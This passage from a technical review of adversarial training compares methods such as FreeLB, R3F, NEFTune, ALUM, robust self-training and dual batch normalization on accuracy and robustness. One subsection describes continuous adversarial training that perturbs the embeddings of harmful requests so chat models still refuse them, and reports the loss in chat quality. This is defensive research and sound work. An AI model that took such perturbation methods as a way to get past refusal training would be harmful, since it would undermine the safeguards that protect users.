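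The paper calls the same spreads variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are standard deviations, the gain on CoLA is far too large to be chance, but the gain on MRPC could well be due to chance. The gain on RTE is probably real, but it amounts to about seven of the 277 development examples. Zhu and colleagues also chose ε, α and K separately for each task, apparently using these same development sets, which would slightly inflate FreeLB's scores. The hidden test sets avoid this problem.

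To test whether FreeLB made the model less sensitive to small changes in word embeddings, the FreeLB paper measured the largest increase in loss that a 2,000-step PGD attack could cause near each example's embeddings. The test used only examples that all the compared models classified correctly. The median increase on RTE was 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00030 after FreeLB. It fell from 0.00061 to 0.00014 on CoLA and from 0.0102 to 0.0036 on MRPC.

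The steadier model was not always the more accurate one. On MRPC, the FreeLB model in this test was steadier than the ordinary model but scored slightly lower, 91.2 against 91.7. On CoLA, a model trained with standard PGD had a median increase in loss about twenty times that of the ordinary model, yet scored almost a point higher. The measure tracks changes in loss, not wrong answers, so it is different from robust accuracy.

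### Is the adversary needed?

Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with other ways of running the attack, but not with random noise. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the adversary altogether. Their method, R3F, adds the following to the ordinary loss:

λ · [ KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + z) ) + KL( p(· | x + z) ‖ p(· | x) ) ]

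Here x is the embedded text, z is random noise and λ sets the weight of the new term. R3F resembles the stronger of the two noise controls on IMDB, but uses only labelled text. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a training step takes as much compute as 4 forward passes with R3F, 3 with ordinary fine-tuning and at least 6 with FreeLB.

Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F and a variant of it match or beat FreeLB on GLUE. However, their headline scores are the best of ten runs, while FreeLB's published scores are medians of five. With a standard deviation of 0.9, as on CoLA, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.4 points above the average, which biases the comparison towards R3F. Better evidence comes from three tasks on which they ran SMART themselves, an adversarial fine-tuning method built on the virtual adversarial loss. Over ten seeds, their noise-based approach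 had a higher median and a higher best score than SMART.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" suggests that methods like SMART and R3F work because ordinary fine-tuning damages the general-purpose features a model learned in pretraining. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of six other tasks. Features from R3F or its variant worked best, followed by those from SMART and then those from ordinary fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, any training that keeps predictions steady could help, even if it doesn't use an adversarial attack.

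Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning chat models, with no second loss. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares two answers to each of 805 prompts, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins against an older model. For LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the Alpaca instruction set, the noise raised the score from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average over four training sets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

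Training with noisy embeddings raised AlpacaEval scores but left scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks about the same. It also made answers longer, and AlpacaEval tends to reward length. After training on Alpaca, answers averaged 1,062 characters with noise and 375 without. Length explains only part of the gain, however. An ordinary LLaMA-1 model scored 32.4%. It scored 48.0% when asked for long, comprehensive answers and 38.6% when forced to write about as much as the noise-trained model, which scored 62.0%.

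Jain and colleagues also compared noise with FreeLB. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1-7B scored 62.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with noise. They tuned FreeLB's settings, but they also picked the noise level by its score on AlpacaEval. The comparison covers one model and one training set, and FreeLB's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is about ten prompts, which could be chance.

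The controls by Miyato and colleagues are still the clearest evidence that adversarial perturbations help more than random ones, because they changed only the direction of the perturbation. However, they tested a small recurrent network. For fine-tuning large pre-trained models, the available comparisons give no good reason to prefer adversarial perturbations to random noise, which takes less compute. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) also argues that random noise should resemble the errors in real data more closely than an attack does, which makes noise the more sensible choice when nobody is attacking the model.

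### Adversarial pre-training

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the virtual adversarial loss earlier, while the model was still learning to guess hidden words. They prefer this loss to one based on the hidden word because several words may fit the same gap. Their method, ALUM, starts with ordinary pre-training, then adds the adversarial loss with a single attack step per update.

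They included a control that the AdvProp experiments lacked: a BERT model with more ordinary training, to match the extra time that ALUM took.

| Pre-training of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5% |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0% |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8% |

SQuAD tests question answering, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Longer training accounts for a third to a half of ALUM's advantage over the shorter ordinary run, and the rest remains when training time is equal. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, so ALUM's gain there is another on a task with plenty of data.

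RoBERTa had already been trained on far more text than BERT, but ALUM, which perturbs word embeddings during training, still improved it. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary training raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9%. Across eight GLUE tasks, ALUM raised six scores, left one unchanged and lowered STS-B from 92.4 to 92.1. Most of these changes were smaller than one point.

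The gains were often larger on test sets designed to be hard for language models. On ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to mislead existing models, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. BERT-base with ALUM reached 50.1%, against 47.8% for the control with longer training. Like ImageNet-A, these fixed test sets don't measure robust accuracy.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the attack with random noise, so their results are stronger evidence for perturbing embeddings during pre-training than for choosing the perturbations adversarially. They suggest that perturbed embeddings may stay closer to real data than perturbed pixels do.

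### Replacing actual words

An attack can also change the text itself, at the risk of changing its meaning. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, compared two ways of choosing replacement words. One picked near-synonyms using embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together. The other used BERT to propose words that fit the sentence. They attacked about a fifth of the training examples before each epoch and used mixed training, with three runs per model.

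| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Synonyms | Words proposed by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% |
| BERT, SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 95.26% | 95.57% | 94.71% |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 88.03% | 86.49% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.26% | 97.45% | 96.84% |
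| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.56% | 91.16% | 88.56% |

Replacing words with synonyms raised standard accuracy in six of eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while replacing them with words proposed by BERT lowered it in all eight. Yoo and Qi attribute the drop to replacements that fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, changing "The film was good" to "The film was bad" produces an equally natural sentence, but if it keeps the original label, the model trains on a wrong label. Both methods lowered accuracy on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and changing a single word can easily alter the answer.

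A comparison without an adversary used paraphrases made by translating training texts into German and back. Synonym attacks gave higher accuracy than these paraphrases in six of the eight cases, again by small margins.

### Chat models in 2026

Researchers now use embedding perturbations mainly to make chat models refuse harmful requests. In continuous adversarial training, they perturb the embeddings of a harmful request and train the model to refuse it anyway. A second part of the loss uses everyday conversations to preserve the model's general ability. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, for example, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) penalise the model when its predictions on ordinary prompts move away from those it made before this training. In preliminary tests, this penalty, together with removing certain limits on the loss, gave a better balance between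 safety and usefulness.

That balance can be poor. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured chat quality on AlpacaEval, correcting for answer length. They compared the original models, the standard method, and their own version, which also evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions.

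| Model | Original | Standard method | Fu and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The standard method lowered every model's score by 14 to 75 points, and Fu and Wang's version outperformed it on only two of the six. These losses are far larger than any gain from FreeLB or ALUM, but the training has a different goal. Miyato and colleagues trained a model to keep giving the correct answer when the text is perturbed, whereas continuous adversarial training teaches a model to replace one kind of answer with a refusal. Fu and Wang don't compare these models with ones trained on the same refusals without perturbations, so the refusal training itself may have caused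 part of the drop in quality.

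## Are the more accurate models also robust?

The more accurate models are mostly not robust. When a network keeps separate parameters for clean and adversarial images, it is more accurate with the clean parameters, but a strong attack then fools it almost every time. A few classifiers have improved in both standard and robust accuracy, though only against particular kinds of attack or very small perturbations.

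### Two classifiers in one network

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, measured both modes. They applied mixed training to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using two sets of batch normalization layers, as in AdvProp. They then attacked the network with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
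|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of layers, clean mode | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two sets of layers, adversarial mode | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| One set of layers | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |

In clean mode, the network classified 9,491 of the 10,000 test photographs correctly, but only about ten under AutoAttack. In adversarial mode, it classified 8,277 correctly, and 4,619 under attack. The two modes use the same convolutional weights and differ only in a small set of normalization parameters. AdvProp keeps the more accurate clean mode and discards the normalization layers that the more robust adversarial mode needs.

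Under PGD, the network with one set of layers looks almost as robust as adversarial mode, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 7.03%. PGD results can therefore greatly overstate the robustness that plain mixed training provides.

These figures may not carry over exactly to AdvProp's ImageNet networks. Xie and colleagues used larger networks and weaker attacks, and were interested only in standard accuracy. For that reason, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as unclear whether AdvProp made its models any more robust. The closest evidence on ImageNet comes from Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer, which had practically no robust accuracy in its clean mode. AdvProp's clean mode probably does no better, since AdvProp never trains that mode on attacked images.

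### Two tasks instead of two kinds of image

The original reason for the second set of layers was that clean and adversarial images produce different feature statistics. Zhang and colleagues found that the statistics hardly differ once both kinds of image pass through layers with the same scale and offset. They also compared attacks with random noise on an ordinarily trained network. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the two shifted the statistics by about the same amount, but noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. The shift in statistics therefore can't explain why attacks are so damaging.

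They then recombined parts of the two modes at test time and found that robustness depended on the scale and offset, not the statistics. With the adversarial mode's scale and offset, robust accuracy was 46.55% when the statistics came from clean images, about the same as the usual 46.19%. With the clean mode's scale and offset, it was practically zero whichever images the statistics came from.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed training gives a network two conflicting tasks, standard accuracy and robustness, and that the network needs some separate parameters to do both. They tested this at ε = 16/255 with a network that had two final layers and shared all its other parameters. The network had 91.43% standard and 1.30% robust accuracy with one final layer, and 60.72% and 16.50% with the other. So the separate parameters don't have to be in the normalization layers.

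Another test used a single set of parameters and penalised the network for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. With one classifier doing both tasks, robust accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, but standard accuracy fell almost 25 points, from 93.70% to 68.86%, though the perturbations were twice the usual size.

One variant, with separate statistics but a shared scale and offset, did better at 8/255. Using the clean statistics for every input, it reached 89.22% standard and 42.95% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 5.7 points below the original network's in clean mode. At 16/255, it had no robust accuracy.

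### Small changes to embeddings, and changed words

Similar caution applies to the gains from perturbed word embeddings. Miyato and colleagues did not intend their method as a defence, and a real attacker would replace whole words instead of making tiny changes to embeddings.

In pre-training with ALUM, Liu and colleagues limited the change in each number of an embedding to 0.00001, but replacing a word changes those numbers far more. Liu and colleagues note that replacing a few words without altering the meaning can fool models like BERT, and they cite an earlier experiment in which an attack lowered an ordinary BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. They say ALUM improves robustness as well as accuracy, but their evidence is higher scores on fixed sets of hard examples, not robust accuracy.

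### When the cost comes from limited data

Robustness can cost accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a small regression problem. Suppose the true rule is

y = x₁ + x₃

and the attacker may add 1 to x₁ and x₂ while subtracting 1 from x₃. This never changes y, so the true rule is unaffected by the attack.

The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many linear rules fit it, and the training method chooses the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃. Now add the perturbed version of that example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give

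y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃

The weight on x₁ is now closer to the truth, but x₂ has a weight of 0.5 when it should have none. If the features are uncorrelated and the average squares of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 10, the extra example raises the mean squared error on new examples from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, even though it is correctly labelled. Enough varied examples would determine all three weights and remove this loss of accuracy, but in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues the loss remains however much data there is.

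Raghunathan and colleagues argue that photographs are like the regression problem, because people can classify them accurately and don't notice the perturbations. This shows that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, but a network might be even more accurate if it used faint patterns that a small perturbation destroys.

If missing data causes the cost, unlabelled data might reduce it. Robust self-training, which several groups had proposed as a way to improve robustness, works as follows:

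1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with a clean loss and an adversarial loss.

In the regression problem, x₂ varies much more than x₁ across the unlabelled inputs, so a wrong weight on x₂ causes more error. Among the rules that fit the labelled example and are unaffected by the perturbation, the method chooses the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. This gives x₁ a weight of 10/11 and x₂ a weight of 1/11, and the error falls to about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and that its error under attack equals its standard error.

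Neural networks come with no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images, the results were:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved adversarial training on both measures, but they also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between the two models that used them. Of those two, the adversarially trained model was 4.6 points less accurate. Without the extra images, the gap was 7.9 points.

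At smaller perturbation sizes, robust self-training had higher standard accuracy than ordinary training. On a smaller network, ordinary training reached 94.63%, while robust self-training reached 95.15% at ε = 2/255 and 95.58% at 1/255. Its robust accuracy at those sizes was 83.50% and 88.74%. However, only robust self-training used unlabelled images. On the larger network, adding unlabelled images to ordinary training raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, more than either gain here, so these results don't show that robustness came without a loss of accuracy.

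The labels from the ordinary model seem to matter for standard accuracy. A related method used the unlabelled images only to keep predictions steady under attack, and its standard accuracy dropped to 83.2%. This loss resembles Miyato and colleagues' result on Rotten Tomatoes.

### Perturbations that resemble real data

A slightly rotated photograph is still realistic. Raghunathan and colleagues tested models against an attacker who can rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size. The attacker tries 775 combinations of rotation and shift and picks the one that is worst for the model.

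| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| One random rotation and shift per image | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 95.0% | 73.9% |

A single fixed classifier therefore improved in both standard accuracy and robustness with no extra data. Choosing the worst of ten changes helped robustness, but choosing changes at random was just as good for standard accuracy. The gain in standard accuracy was only 40 to 50 more test images classified correctly, which could partly be chance.

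Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) hypothesized more broadly that adversarial examples improve accuracy if they remain realistic. An attack on individual pixels can easily produce an image that no camera would. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that Stutz and colleagues instead perturbed the internal code from which a generative model produces an image. If the generative model is good, the result still looks real, and training on it is much like having more data. Kireev and colleagues add that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generative model, and that nobody had got it to work beyond simple image datasets.

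Liu and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why perturbed embeddings help language models, but they leave the analysis to future work. It is hard to say what would make an embedding realistic when it matches no actual word. Yoo and Qi's experiments with real words fit the hypothesis better, since near-synonyms usually helped and replacements that could change the meaning did not.

### Very small perturbations

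Another possibility is that the usual perturbations are too large. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of several sizes and tested it on clean images and on images with the same types of corruption as ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% |
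| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.6% |

Even at 1/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 1.8 points, but it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.1 points. At 8/255 that gain had disappeared, and accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%. Robustness to corrupted images is therefore different from robustness to attacks, and the best perturbation size for one may be poor for the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training changed standard accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

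AdvProp was no more accurate than ordinary training on clean images here, so its ImageNet gains don't extend to every dataset. AugMix, which blends randomly altered versions of an image and uses no adversarial attack, was more accurate than AdvProp on both tests.

### Bird sounds

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, report a clearer case of one fixed classifier gaining in both accuracy and robustness. They trained models to recognise species from recordings that mostly feature a single bird, then tested them on field recordings from stationary microphones, which have overlapping calls and much more background noise. They scored the models by mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every species, a model ranks all the recordings that contain it above all those that don't.

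Adversarial training raised a standard convolutional network's average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41. It raised the average score of a second model, which compares each sound with learned examples of every species, from 0.38 to 0.42. The second model's largest gain on a single test set was from 0.25 to 0.32, but its score on the easiest set stayed at 0.68. Heinrich and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on standardised spectrograms (images of a sound's frequencies over time), so this value isn't comparable with ε on the pixel scale. They chose it using a separate dataset.

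The robustness score is 1 if an attack has no effect and 0 if it destroys the model's performance. Against attacks on the model's output at ε = 0.01, adversarial training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.03 to 0.15 for the second. At ε = 0.05 and above, the score was close to zero for every model, even though training used perturbations of 0.1. This may be partly because training used only a single-step attack.

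Both models gained accuracy and robustness, but they were robust only to tiny perturbations. The accuracy gain was also measured on recordings that differ greatly from the training data, so it doesn't show that adversarial training would help on new recordings similar to the training data, the kind of test used for standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. And the method perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs, so the altered inputs may not account for the whole gain.

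### Can one classifier do both?

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a limit that applies to any classifier, however much data is available:

standard error + error under attack ≥ share of inputs whose predicted class the attacker can change

If an attacker can change a classifier's prediction for an input, either the original prediction or the new one must be wrong. So if a classifier misclassifies 5% of unmodified inputs and an attacker can change 30% of its predictions, its error under attack must be at least 25%.

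To be both accurate and robust, a classifier must, for almost every input, give the same answer at every point within ε of it. If no highly accurate classifier does this, a robust classifier must be less accurate. This is the case in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, but not in the regression problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, where attacks never change the true rule's answer. Bahmani's theorem doesn't establish which of these problems photographs resemble.

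Recent measurements on CIFAR-10 still show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 at several perturbation sizes and attacked each version at 8/255 with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% |
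| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Hou and Liu's method | 93.85% | 45.16% |

The two figures in the last row come from different settings of one network, so they don't show that a single fixed classifier can avoid most of the trade-off. Hou and Liu's network takes the size of the attack, ε, as an extra input, and a small added network converts it into a scale and offset for the features. The first figure uses ε = 0 and the second uses ε = 8/255. This works much like a network with a clean mode and an adversarial mode, except that it can also take settings in between. To get both figures in practice, someone would have to know which images an attacker had altered.

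Hou and Liu also trained a fixed classifier on a mixture of perturbation sizes. It had 87.59% standard and 39.21% robust accuracy, a compromise between the models trained at 4/255 and 8/255. Wu and colleagues' fixed classifier did far better on both measures, but it has no ordinarily trained counterpart, so we can't tell how much standard accuracy it lost in exchange for robustness.

Better training may still reduce the loss of standard accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Changing the perturbation size for these borderline images had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while a suitably reduced size improved standard accuracy. For the other images, full-sized perturbations were essential to robustness. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come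 from perturbing borderline images more than robustness requires.
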